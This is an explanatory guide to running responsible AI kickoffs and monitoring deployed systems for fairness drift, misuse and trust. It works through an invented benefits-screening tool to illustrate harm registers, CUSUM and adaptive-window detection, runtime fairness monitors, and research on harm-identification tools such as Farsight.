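# Responsible AI kickoffs and post-deployment monitoring for fairness, misuse and trust

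## What a kickoff and post-deployment monitoring involve

A responsible AI kickoff is a structured exercise at the start of an AI project in which the team works out whom the system could harm, how, and what to do about it. Post-deployment monitoring is ongoing measurement while people use the system. Teams need both because a kickoff can identify only the harms its participants can imagine, and bias, misuse and changes in users' trust often appear months later.

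In an interview for LogRocket's *Leader Spotlight*, Asma Syeda, a director of product management at Zoom, describes an AI risk engine she once led work on that was supposed to eliminate bias. Three months after launch, the team discovered that the engine was systematically filtering out qualified candidates from certain demographic groups. Before an AI project kicks off, Syeda gathers engineers, frontline employees, customer service staff and customers and asks them who could be harmed, what could go wrong and what the team is assuming about its users. She says million-dollar mistakes have been caught in these half-hour conversations, though this is her own recollection and hard to check.

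"Responsible AI kickoff" is a practitioners' label with no standard definition. *Living Ethics in AI*, from Salesforce AI Research, describes a workshop where 36 practitioners from 29 organizations identified "processes to kickoff every project" as one of three main categories of work. Other companies use different names. Atlassian, for example, offers teams a "Responsible Technology Review Template" in *Less noise, more signal*.

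The exercise borrows from three established ones. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* describes harm modelling as an informal framework for product teams, similar to threat modelling, in which security engineers list the ways an attacker could get in. An impact assessment is a more formal document that a team fills in and reviewers examine. The Software Engineering Institute's *Impact Assessment / Harms Analysis Templates* (2023) lists Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment among existing models and assumes that teams assess impact before or early in development and then continuously in operation. A premortem is a meeting in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why.

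### The kickoff, step by step

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the steps. A public agency wants a tool that flags benefit applications for investigation. The tool gives each application a score, which estimates the chance that the applicant is ineligible, and flags every application that scores above a cut-off. A caseworker reviews each flag and decides whether to open an investigation. The agency withholds payment during an investigation. The applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which could stand for any division that matters, such as first language or disability.

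The team begins by stating the system's purpose. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), this statement covers who will use the system, how they do the task today, what value the system should deliver and how it improves on current practice. The description of current practice is easy to skip, but without it nobody can later tell whether the tool made things worse. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds two questions: whether the task needs machine learning at all, and whether the model could hurt people even if it succeeds. The benefits tool could, because a correct flag may still cut off a family's income over a paperwork error.

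Microsoft then has teams list as many uses of the system as they can, however outlandish, before sorting them. An intended use is one the team designs and tests for. An unsupported use is foreseeable, but the team has not designed or tested for it. Misuse covers hacking, deliberate harm and honest mistakes in operation. The guide's example is a fictional hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay. Its intended uses are allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts, and a staff member who hacks the system to change the shifts is misusing it. The two unsupported uses are arguably the most alarming on the list, though neither involves a hacker or a malfunction. Insurers could deny benefits for stays longer than the prediction, and staff could refuse treatment when the system predicts a full ward.

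The team then marks the high-stakes uses, which Microsoft calls "sensitive". These include uses that could significantly affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. In the hospital example, the team decides that every use on its list qualifies. The benefits tool is high-stakes when used as intended, because it affects whether people get money to live on. Its most obvious misuse is a caseworker checking whether a neighbour has been flagged.

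Next, the team lists the stakeholders. Microsoft defines direct stakeholders as the people who interact with the system, including those it makes predictions about, whether or not they chose to take part. Indirect stakeholders, such as relatives, bystanders and whole communities, are affected by the system without interacting with it. For the benefits tool, the direct stakeholders are caseworkers, applicants and the staff who can switch the tool off, and the indirect ones include applicants' children and the landlords waiting for rent. It helps to split groups. The fictional hospital team, for example, lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately because predictions are less accurate for emergencies and the staff handling them are under more stress.

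The list depends partly on who attends. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* recommends including developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of work often stalls in mixed teams, partly because of how technical staff communicate their intentions and how non-technical colleagues are supported in evaluating harms. Microsoft's recommendation also has a more basic gap, because it leaves out the people the system affects. Applicants in group B, for example, may know why the system treats their paperwork as unusual when the data scientists don't.

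The team can now write down harms, using Microsoft's fill-in sentences for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. Each sentence links a feature and a use to a specific stakeholder and harm. For example, a team might write, "If caseworkers use the flags to choose whom to investigate, eligible applicants in group B could lose weeks of income." "The model may be biased" does not fit the template because it names no stakeholder or specific harm. Smith and colleagues sort harms into types that a team can use as a checklist: allocative harms, where people lose resources or opportunities; quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups; representational harms, such as stereotyping; and interpersonal and societal harms. Microsoft also has teams ask what each kind of error would do. If a filter for suspicious websites blocks a legitimate site, the owner loses traffic.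 If it lets a malicious site through, users are exposed, and children may suffer more than adults.

A premortem helps people raise doubts that they often keep to themselves in kickoff meetings. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a leader who briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein gives the example of a project to bring computer algorithms to military air-campaign planners. One team member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers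 already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. However, Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the method thin.

A good session identifies more potential harms than a team can handle at once, so the team ranks them by likelihood and severity. SCSP's *Calculating Magnitude of Each Specific Harm/Benefit* has users score both and multiply the scores. The product is useful for sorting, but on a scale from 1 to 5 it gives a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5), so severity is also worth considering separately. In Microsoft's *Identify potential harms*, teams also test for the highest-ranked harms before documenting and sharing them, which removes those that testing does not confirm.

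Many exercises stop about here. The summary table in Microsoft's 2022 guide has columns for the harm, the matching company goal and ideas for mitigation, but none for who will monitor the harm after launch. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, which serves US Defense Department projects, goes further. Teams write short "Statements of Concern", each with an estimated impact and likelihood, and the risk assessment behind them covers who is responsible and how the team will monitor each risk. The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action*, a playbook for product teams, adds the remaining step of deciding beforehand what the team will do when a metric crosses a threshold.

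Together, these give each harm a named owner, a signal the team can measure, and a trigger, which is the value of the signal at which the owner must act. The owner needs the power to act, and Tradewind AI's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* includes a question about whether the person in charge of changes has the authority to order corrective action and can see all of the system's inputs and outputs.

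### Basic measures of fairness

Teams usually monitor for unequal treatment by comparing error rates between groups. One of these is the false-positive rate, the percentage of people who should not be flagged but are. If group A has 1,000 eligible applicants and the tool wrongly flags 50 of them, the rate is 5 percent. This differs from the share of flags that are wrong. If the tool flags 200 people in group A in total, those 50 mistakes are 25 percent of its flags.

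Risk scores are calibrated when they match how often applications turn out to be ineligible. Of 100 applications with a score of 30 percent, about 30 should be ineligible. If only 15 are, the score overstates the risk, and a caseworker who takes it at face value will think each application is twice as likely to be ineligible as it is.

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on a chosen performance measure. If the false-positive rate is 5 percent in group A and 6 percent in group B, the gap is one percentage point. Fairness drift is a change in that gap over time. If group B's rate later rises to 9 percent while group A's stays at 5 percent, the gap grows from one point to four.

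Whether the tool seems fair can depend on the measure used. Suppose it gives only two scores, 10 percent and 50 percent, both perfectly calibrated in both groups, and flags everyone with the higher score. Among 1,000 applicants in group A, 100 get the high score. Half of those are eligible, so the tool wrongly flags 50 of the group's 860 eligible people, or about 6 percent. Among 1,000 applicants in group B, 300 get the high score, and the tool wrongly flags 150 of 780 eligible people, or about 19 percent. The false-positive rates differ by 13 points even though the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. The agency has to decide at the kickoff which measure it cares about, and the false-positive rate is more relevant to people who are entitled to the money and do not get it on time. The Vector Institute advises tracking several metrics and being able to split them by subgroup, which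 at least makes such conflicts visible.

### The harm register

The written result of a kickoff is the harm register. Here are three rows for the benefits tool, with likelihood and severity rated from 1 to 5.

| Harm | People affected | Likelihood × severity | Owner | Signal | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongly flags eligible people in group B more often than those in group A | Eligible applicants in group B and their households | 4 × 4 = 16 | Head of data science | False-positive rate in each group, from full checks on a random sample of all applications | A gap of 3 percentage points in any quarter |
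| Staff use flags to target individuals | Applicants whom a staff member knows or dislikes | 2 × 5 = 10 | Head of internal audit | Log of who opens or reruns which application | Any lookup outside a caseworker's own caseload without a recorded reason |
| Caseworkers stop checking the flags | Eligible applicants whom the tool wrongly flags | 4 × 3 = 12 | Head of casework | Share of planted wrong flags that caseworkers reject | Below 80 percent in any quarter |

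The first row relies on a random sample because the agency normally investigates only the applications that the tool flags, so it never learns how many of the people it left alone were eligible. The third row uses planted cases, which are flags that the agency knows to be wrong and mixes into the ordinary queue. Counting how often caseworkers overrule the tool would be easier, but a falling count could mean either that they have stopped looking or that the tool has improved. The triggers are judgements, and no formula can settle whether to use 3 points or 2. Fixing a number early helps because people find it harder to explain away a bad result when they agreed in advance what would count as one.

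### Monitoring after deployment

The last two columns of the register are, in effect, a monitoring plan. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define post-deployment monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). "Post-deployment" is the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation, so a limited trial with real applicants counts as deployment. "Monitoring" is any measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering, so a one-off survey of caseworkers counts too. The scope includes the system and the components that interact directly with it, but not wider matters such as economic trends. Rao, Keller and colleagues focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning, which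 would include the benefits tool.

They argue for monitoring because most tests before release are run in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and because many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof supporting continuous monitoring and updating for AI security.

Rao and colleagues drew up six categories of monitoring from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented tool.

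| Category | What it measures | Example for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Overall false-positive rate |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Hours of downtime each month |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Share of planted wrong flags that caseworkers reject |
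| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Lookups outside a caseworker's caseload |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Share of flagged applicants who receive the required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Misuse belongs mainly under security, but Rao and colleagues place breaches of acceptable-use policies under compliance. The caseworker who looks up a neighbour breaks the agency's rules without attacking anything, so if security and compliance are separate teams, each could reasonably leave the case to the other. Naming one owner in the register prevents that. Trust falls under human factors, along with how users change their behaviour as they get used to a system. The main concern there is appropriate reliance, which means accepting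 the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The planted flags test whether users reject wrong output.

None of the six categories is specifically for fairness. The closest match is a workshop participant's question, filed under large-scale impacts, about how to see that certain groups are not suffering a disproportionate share of adverse events. An agency that used the six categories as its dashboard headings could therefore miss a fairness gap. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of eligible applicants and its false-positive rate rises from 6 to 9 percent while group A's stays at 5. The overall rate rises only from 5.1 to 5.4 percent, which looks like noise even though the register's trigger has already gone off.

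A trigger starts a staged response that runs from investigation through restriction and rollback (returning to an earlier version) to withdrawal. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit* calls for procedures to deactivate or roll back deployed systems that behave in unintended ways, and for regular updates to the Statements of Concern. The updates are needed because monitoring also finds harms that nobody listed. Microsoft gives the example of a system that uses infrared cameras to verify people logging in to a device. Monitoring showed that it failed five times more often at weekends, when people logged in from places with more infrared light. A kickoff team would probably not have anticipated this. Once found, such a failure needs a row in the register, with an owner and a trigger like any other.

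## Theory: why some harms appear late and how a monitor detects them

Microsoft's infrared login system failed at weekends because people used it in places where nobody had tested it. Many late harms have a similar cause. A team often can't predict the specific failure, but there are only a few ways live use can come to differ from a test.

### Why tests before launch miss harms

A test before launch measures a system on cases from one period. The result carries over to live use only while the mix of cases and the relation between what a case looks like and its true outcome stay the same. Statisticians write the first as P(X), the distribution of inputs, and the second as P(Y | X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. For the benefits tool, X is the content of an application and Y is whether the applicant is eligible.

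A change in P(X) is input drift. Suppose that 90 percent of eligible applicants in group B have standard documents, and the tool wrongly flags 8 percent of them. The other 10 percent have foreign documents, and the tool wrongly flags 28 percent of those. The group's false-positive rate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10 percent. Then a resettlement programme raises the share with foreign documents to 30 percent, and the rate becomes 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 28 = 14 percent. The model and its error rate for each kind of document haven't changed. A test on last year's applications would have given the correct rate for that year, 10 percent.

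A change in P(Y | X) is usually called concept drift. If the legislature raises the income limit, some applicants who were ineligible become eligible, and a score of 50 percent that was calibrated in spring is too high by autumn. Checking the inputs would not reveal this, because the applications look the same as before. Drift also varies in speed. A new law takes effect overnight, and students may apply in large numbers every September and then disappear from the data. Migration changes the mix of applicants over months, and this gradual kind of drift is the easiest to mistake for noise. A study of Veterans Affairs data, described later, looks at how fairness changes over time.

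The system's own decisions can cause drift too. Suppose one in ten applicants is ineligible in each of two groups, A and B, and caseworkers investigate a random 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, they will find about 10 ineligible people in A and 20 in B. If the agency retrains the tool on these records and counts everyone it never investigated as eligible, the new version will rate group B as twice as risky as group A. It will then flag more of group B, which produces more records of the same kind. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the system's own decisions as one of two basic sources of change in live systems, along with outside events.

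Harms can also appear late because people adapt to a system. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi et al., 2025) gives the example of a college that announces a cut-off grade for admission. Students below the cut-off can pay for private tuition to reach it, so a high cut-off imposes a cost even on well-qualified students. Past exam results don't reflect that spending because it starts only after the announcement. Using a chatbot can also change the user. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2025) points out that someone who talks to an AI companion every day for months may make decisions differently or feel worse, even if every reply would pass a standard safety test. Most such tests score one reply at a time and assume one kind of user.

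Finally, small tests rarely contain rare events. A test on 1,000 applications has about a 10 percent chance of including something that happens once in 10,000, but an agency that handles 100,000 applications a year should expect about ten such events. If all 1,000 test cases go well, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 300 failures a year. Logs of real use are large enough to contain such cases, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, but finding deliberate abuse requires separate search methods.

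### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1982 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its social consequences. By the time the consequences are apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) apply the dilemma to the impact statements that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began to require that year. They read 35 papers accepted by the conference. Some authors assumed that only users could have bad intentions, some thought of harm only in terms of war or mass disaster, and some left the ethics to whoever would deploy the work. Boyarskaya and her co-authors conjecture that such gaps often come from "failures of imagination",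 a phrase from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. They doubt that checklists would fix this, because a general list misses what is particular to a system and can narrow what people think of. The sample is small and covers only researchers writing about their own papers, so a mixed group in a kickoff might do better.

They recommend considering more kinds of stakeholders and uses, and involving affected people and outside experts over time. This helps with harms that somebody could have foreseen, but not with the resettlement programme, which didn't exist when the agency held its kickoff.

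A kickoff can help most with harms of that sort by making later changes easier. The agency can keep the previous process in working order as a fallback and avoid a contract that charges for every modification. It can also start the random checks and record group membership from the first day, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline afterwards. These steps are much easier to take at the kickoff than two years later. They also don't depend on correct predictions, so they probably deserve more of the meeting than they usually get.

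### How noisy a fairness gap is

Suppose the agency has done all this. Each week its full checks on a random sample identify 800 eligible applicants in group A and 200 in group B. The tool wrongly flags 10 percent of each group until the resettlement programme pushes group B's rate to 14 percent. The number of wrongly flagged people in group B in the sample then rises from about 20 a week to about 28.

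Chance alone moves these counts from week to week. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value. For a gap between two rates it is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

where p is the rate in each group and n is the number of people checked. Before the change, this gives √(0.1 × 0.9/800 + 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.0237, or about 2.4 percentage points. The second term is four times the first, so checking more people in group A would hardly help. Even with an unlimited sample from A, the standard error would be 2.1 points, while doubling the sample from B brings it down to 1.8.

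An ordinary significance test raises an alarm when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 4.6 points here. The true gap after the change is only 4 points, so the test detects it in about 40 percent of weeks. The gap would have to reach about 7 points for the test to detect it in 80 percent of weeks.

Smaller groups make this much worse. If the agency splits group B into ten subgroups and checks 20 eligible people in each, the standard error of the gap between one subgroup and group A is 6.8 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes calculating the smallest detectable disparity for each group size and marking a "no-power zone" where the data are too thin to support a finding of unfairness. Tiny groups can also inflate the measured gap. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested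 models on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants. One model had an error-rate gap of 1.0, the largest possible, on test data that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without such tiny groups, the gap was 0.296.

The size of a group can also mislead. If the agency compared how often the tool misses ineligible people in each group, only the ineligible people in each sample would count. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) make this point about medical risk models, where a comparison of missed cases depends on the number of sick patients in the smaller group.

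### Why repeated tests mislead

A significance test limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test, but a monitoring team runs one every week. If nothing has changed, the weekly test still has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding a gap that disadvantages group B. This produces one false alarm every 40 weeks on average, and a 73 percent chance of at least one in a year. If the team tests ten independent subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 22 percent every week, and people will probably stop opening the alerts after a month or two.

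Pooling all the data since launch and testing again each week doesn't solve this. Each new test is another chance for a false alarm, and the older data dilute any recent change.

Clean audit results are just as easy to misread. Roy and colleagues list three explanations that would all produce the same printed result: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

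### CUSUM

Suppose the weekly gaps after the change are 4, 3, 4.5 and 4 points. Each passes the weekly test, although four such weeks in a row would be very unlikely by chance. In quality control, a test that judges each period separately is called a Shewhart chart. It ignores past observations, a weakness that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls "information loss".

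The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps them. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and it takes one line:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the gap in week t, k is an allowance that the rule subtracts every week, and S starts at zero. The agency investigates when S passes a threshold h. If k = 2, h = 6 and the gaps in the last two weeks before the change are 1 and −3 points, S stays at 0 in both weeks. It then rises to 2, 3, 5.5 and 7.5, so the alarm comes in the fourth week after the change. Without the floor at zero, a long run of weeks with gaps below k would make S negative, and a later harm would take longer to detect.

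The allowance is 2 because that is halfway between the normal gap of 0 and the 4-point gap the agency wants to catch. Before the change, S tends to fall by 2 a week until it reaches the floor, and afterwards it tends to rise by 2 a week. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give half the shift as the best value. This follows from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one possible gap fits a week's figure than another. For bell-shaped data with a constant spread, a true gap of 4 fits better than a true gap of 0 exactly when the figure is above 2.

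In its general form, CUSUM adds up these log-likelihood ratios. Xie and colleagues report that a slight variant has the shortest worst-case delay of any rule with the same false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. An agency whose applications vary with the season does not quite meet either assumption.

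### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold catches a change sooner but also produces more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th observation, a change far too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations after it occurs. With a threshold of 1, it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112, before the shift.

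Agencies can estimate both quantities before they choose. The average run length, or ARL, is the average number of periods until an alarm. For a single-week test it is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in any one week. For CUSUM, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

ARL = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = H + 1.166

Δ is the average weekly movement of the sum before the floor applies, and H is the threshold, both in standard errors. With k = 2 and h = 6, if there is no change, Δ = −2/2.37 = −0.84 and b = 6/2.37 + 1.166 = 3.70, so a false alarm occurs about every 350 weeks. If group B's rate is 14 percent, the standard error rises to 2.67 points. Then Δ = 2/2.67 = 0.75 and b = 3.41, and the alarm takes 3.7 weeks on average.

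The table compares two versions of each rule. The last column covers a smaller rise, to 12 percent, where Δ is zero and the formula reduces to b².

| Rule | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise to 14% | Weeks to detect a rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single week, gap above 4.6 points | 40 | 2.5 | 7 |
| CUSUM, k = 2, h = 3 | 39 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Single week, gap above 6.6 points | 350 | 5.9 | 28 |
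| CUSUM, k = 2, h = 6 | 350 | 3.7 | 13 |

If the agency accepts a false alarm every nine months, CUSUM is barely better than the ordinary test. It helps more when false alarms have to be rare, for instance because each one takes caseworkers off their queue to recheck files. At one false alarm in nearly seven years, CUSUM detects the larger rise about two weeks sooner than the ordinary test and the smaller rise about fifteen weeks sooner. The choice hardly matters for a sudden, severe failure. If a bad software update raised group B's rate to 25 percent, either of the stricter rules would almost certainly catch it in the first week.

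Raising the CUSUM threshold is worthwhile up to a point. Doubling h from 3 to 6 makes false alarms nine times rarer and delays detection of the larger rise by only a week and a half. A derivation in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains why. For a threshold of b on the log-likelihood scale, the interval between false alarms exceeds e^b, so it grows at least exponentially, while the upper bound on the average detection delay grows roughly in proportion to b.

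A third option is the trigger in the harm register, a gap of 3 points in any quarter. A quarter's data reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points, so false alarms are very rare, and a full quarter at the higher rate sets off the trigger about nine times in ten. Because changes usually begin partway through a quarter, the average delay is about 17 weeks. The agency could reasonably keep the quarterly figure as its formal trigger for action and use the weekly CUSUM to decide when to start investigating.

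These intervals depend on an accurate baseline. If group B's normal rate were 11 percent instead of 10, the same CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 45 weeks. Roy and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran CUSUM on fairness gaps in simulations of 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the randomly generated cohort than on the disease, and they conclude that a threshold tuned on one cohort does not transfer to another. All their data are synthetic, but the same problem is plausible in real data, which are messier. An agency should set its threshold from its own records rather than copy a neighbour's.

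Narla's monitor measured excess over a fixed limit instead of change from a baseline. It tracked the gap between groups in how often a model gave a positive prediction, added up any excess over 0.11, and raised an alarm once the total passed 0.1. Across 21 combinations of model and dataset, it flagged nine within two steps because they had never met the usual 0.1 standard, even after a correction meant to make them fairer. It flagged another five seven or eight steps into an artificial drift back towards unfairness. The remaining seven never triggered it, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough. As Narla acknowledges, none of the drift was real, so the experiment shows how such a monitor behaves, not how often deployed systems need one.

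### Adaptive windowing

To use CUSUM, the agency has to decide in advance what size of change to catch. A team that compares this month with last month has to guess how quickly changes happen. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents a method called ADWIN that avoids that guess. It keeps a window of recent data and adjusts the window's length to the rate of change in the data. For group B, the data would be a 1 for each eligible person the tool wrongly flags and a 0 for each one it does not flag.

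1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Try different points at which to split the window into an older part and a newer part.
3. At each split, compare the two averages. The less data there is in either part, the larger the difference must be to count.
4. If a difference is large enough, report a change and drop the oldest data. Repeat until no split shows such a difference.
5. Use the average of the remaining data as the current rate.

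While nothing changes, the window grows and the estimate becomes more precise. After the resettlement programme begins, the window shrinks until it holds mostly newer data. Investigators can use its new length to estimate roughly when the change happened, then compare that date with policy changes and software releases. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false positives and false negatives, and describe a faster version that needs less memory.

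ADWIN is normally slower than a CUSUM aimed at the right size of change, because it makes many comparisons and each has to meet a stricter threshold than a single test would. The agency would also need a window for each group. If a new form raises the false-positive rate equally in A and B, ADWIN will detect drift in both windows even though the fairness gap has not changed.

### Missing outcomes and missing groups

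All these methods require data on who was eligible and which group each person belongs to. Agencies often get this data late or not at all.

Delay is the simplest problem. If a full check takes eight weeks, the average time to detect the rise to 14 percent grows from 3.7 weeks to nearly 12. The cases that close first tend to be the simple ones. If foreign documents take longer to verify, figures based on those early cases will leave out many of the people whom the tool wrongly flags. It is safer to group cases by week of application and wait until nearly all of them have closed. In the meantime, the agency can track the share of each group that the tool flags, which requires no outcomes. A sudden rise for group B is a reason to investigate, though the agency can't tell from the rise alone whether the tool has become less accurate or ineligible applications have increased.

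Detection is harder when the agency learns outcomes only for the people it flags, because it can then calculate the share of flags that are wrong but not the false-positive rate. If half the flags in group B are wrong and the tool starts flagging twice as many people in that group with the same accuracy, the number of eligible people under investigation doubles. A dashboard built on investigated cases would still show that 50 percent of flags are wrong.

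The register's random sample solves this, and it need not be large if the agency weights it. Suppose caseworkers check everyone the tool flags and 1 in 50 of the people it doesn't. In group B they find 280 eligible people among the flagged and 35 among the sampled unflagged. Each of those 35 represents 50 people, or 1,750 in all, so the false-positive rate is about 280/(280 + 1,750) = 14 percent. This estimates the right quantity, though with only 35 people in the sampled group it could easily be off by 2 points.

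Agencies may also have no record of group membership. They can guess it from names or postcodes, but errors in the guess shrink the measured gap. Suppose the agency labels 200 people as group B and 800 as group A each week, but 60 people in each set belong to the other group. The measured rates become 12.8 and 10.3 percent, so a true gap of 4 points is measured as 2.5. The average CUSUM delay rises from 3.7 weeks to about 8. Asking applicants directly gives better labels, but people who distrust the agency may decline to answer, and they may also have the most to report.

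A diagnosis of what caused a disparity can also be wrong without any warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to test whether a disparity came through features that stand in for group membership. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of stand-in features, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was responsible, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

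### What runtime fairness monitors guarantee

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks software while it runs, have worked out what a fairness monitor can guarantee under conditions like these. Cano and colleagues model each decision about a person as a coin toss. The coin's bias is the underlying rate, which may change from one toss to the next, and a fairness gap is the difference between two coins' biases. After each toss, the monitor gives a range for the quantity of interest, such as 8 to 12 percent, with a stated level of confidence.

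"95 percent confidence" can refer to a pointwise or a uniform guarantee. Under a pointwise guarantee, the range has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at any given moment. Under a uniform guarantee, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the range contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones. The difference matters because the monitor tests repeatedly. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor with only a pointwise guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs forever.

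For a coin whose bias never changes, the margins of error after t tosses are

pointwise: √[ ln(2/δ) / (2t) ]

uniform: √[ 1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t ]

where δ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. After one week and 200 eligible people in group B, the margins are 9.6 and 20 points, which makes both useless for this agency. After a year and 10,400 people, they are 1.3 and 3.0 points. An agency that might act in any week needs the uniform version and has to accept a range more than twice as wide.

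Monitors of this type make the large assumption that bias stays fixed over time. Suppose group B's rate is 10 percent for a year and then 14 percent for a quarter. The average over the whole period is 10.8 percent, with a pointwise range of 9.6 to 12.0. That range is correct for the average since launch but wrong for the people applying now, whose rate is 14 percent. The uniform range is also wrong for them, because it stops at 13.5. Such a monitor is suitable for showing that a stable system is fair, but not for detecting drift.

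Cano and colleagues summarize what monitors can estimate under weaker or different assumptions. Several rows in the table below involve a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one.

| Assumption about how the rate behaves | What the monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The share of outcomes so far, exactly, but not the long-run share |
| It never changes | Past, current and long-run rates |
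| It follows a Markov chain whose states the monitor receives as data | Rates up to a chosen future point |
| It follows a hidden Markov chain that has settled into its long-run pattern, with a known limit on how long settling takes | The long-run rate only |
| It starts at an unknown value and moves by a known amount after each outcome | The current rate and the average so far |

The impossibility result in the first row can be shown with a coin that always lands tails until some unknown moment and always lands heads afterwards. Before that moment, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a coin that will land tails forever, so no monitor can give a reliable range for the long-run share of heads. Similarly, no amount of clean monitoring data can prove that a system will stay fair without some assumption about how it can change.

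A monitor that assumes a fixed bias can be misled when the data come from a hidden Markov chain. Suppose a system switches very rarely between a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, but the monitor would receive mostly heads for a long time and report with high confidence that the system is biased. The safer monitor reports a wider range when the system takes longer to settle to its long-run average.

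Henzinger and colleagues tested monitors for both kinds of Markov chain on simulated lending and college admissions. The monitors needed no access to the model's internals and updated in less than a millisecond after each observation, so computing time is no obstacle. For hidden chains, they argue that an agency can reasonably assume a settled pattern once a system has run for a long time. This assumption doesn't cover the months just after launch, when an agency has most reason to worry. The approach in the last row of the table has a different weakness, because an agency would rarely know how much each decision changes the rate.

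Software for this kind of monitoring is becoming easier to use. *FairMon* (2026) lets analysts write fairness rules with probability operators and follow the results on line plots as data arrive. But it cannot supply missing outcomes. In their loan example, Cano and colleagues assume that the bank eventually learns whether each applicant would have repaid, including those it turned down. They note that this is the classical assumption in machine learning. Real banks don't learn this about the applicants they turn down, so for false-positive rates these guarantees are usable only where someone checks a random sample, as the benefits agency does.

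## Experiments and field trials of harm-identification exercises

An agency is unlikely to pay to check a random sample unless somebody at the kickoff has named the harm the check would reveal. Researchers have tested several ways to help people name more harms, mostly in short sessions that measure what people write down. Very few of the tests follow a project to see what changed.

### The Farsight experiment

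The most detailed test comes from *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which describes a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts, the plain-language instructions that steer a language model. The researchers first interviewed ten Google employees who did this work. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. One engineer admitted to using compliance checklists only when required to.

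Farsight sits inside the prompt editor. A warning symbol becomes more conspicuous when a prompt resembles past incidents. Clicking it opens a sidebar with news reports of those incidents, along with possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. The full version adds a tree diagram that branches from the prompt to uses, then stakeholders, then harms, and the user can edit, delete or add to any branch. Farsight Lite leaves out the tree.

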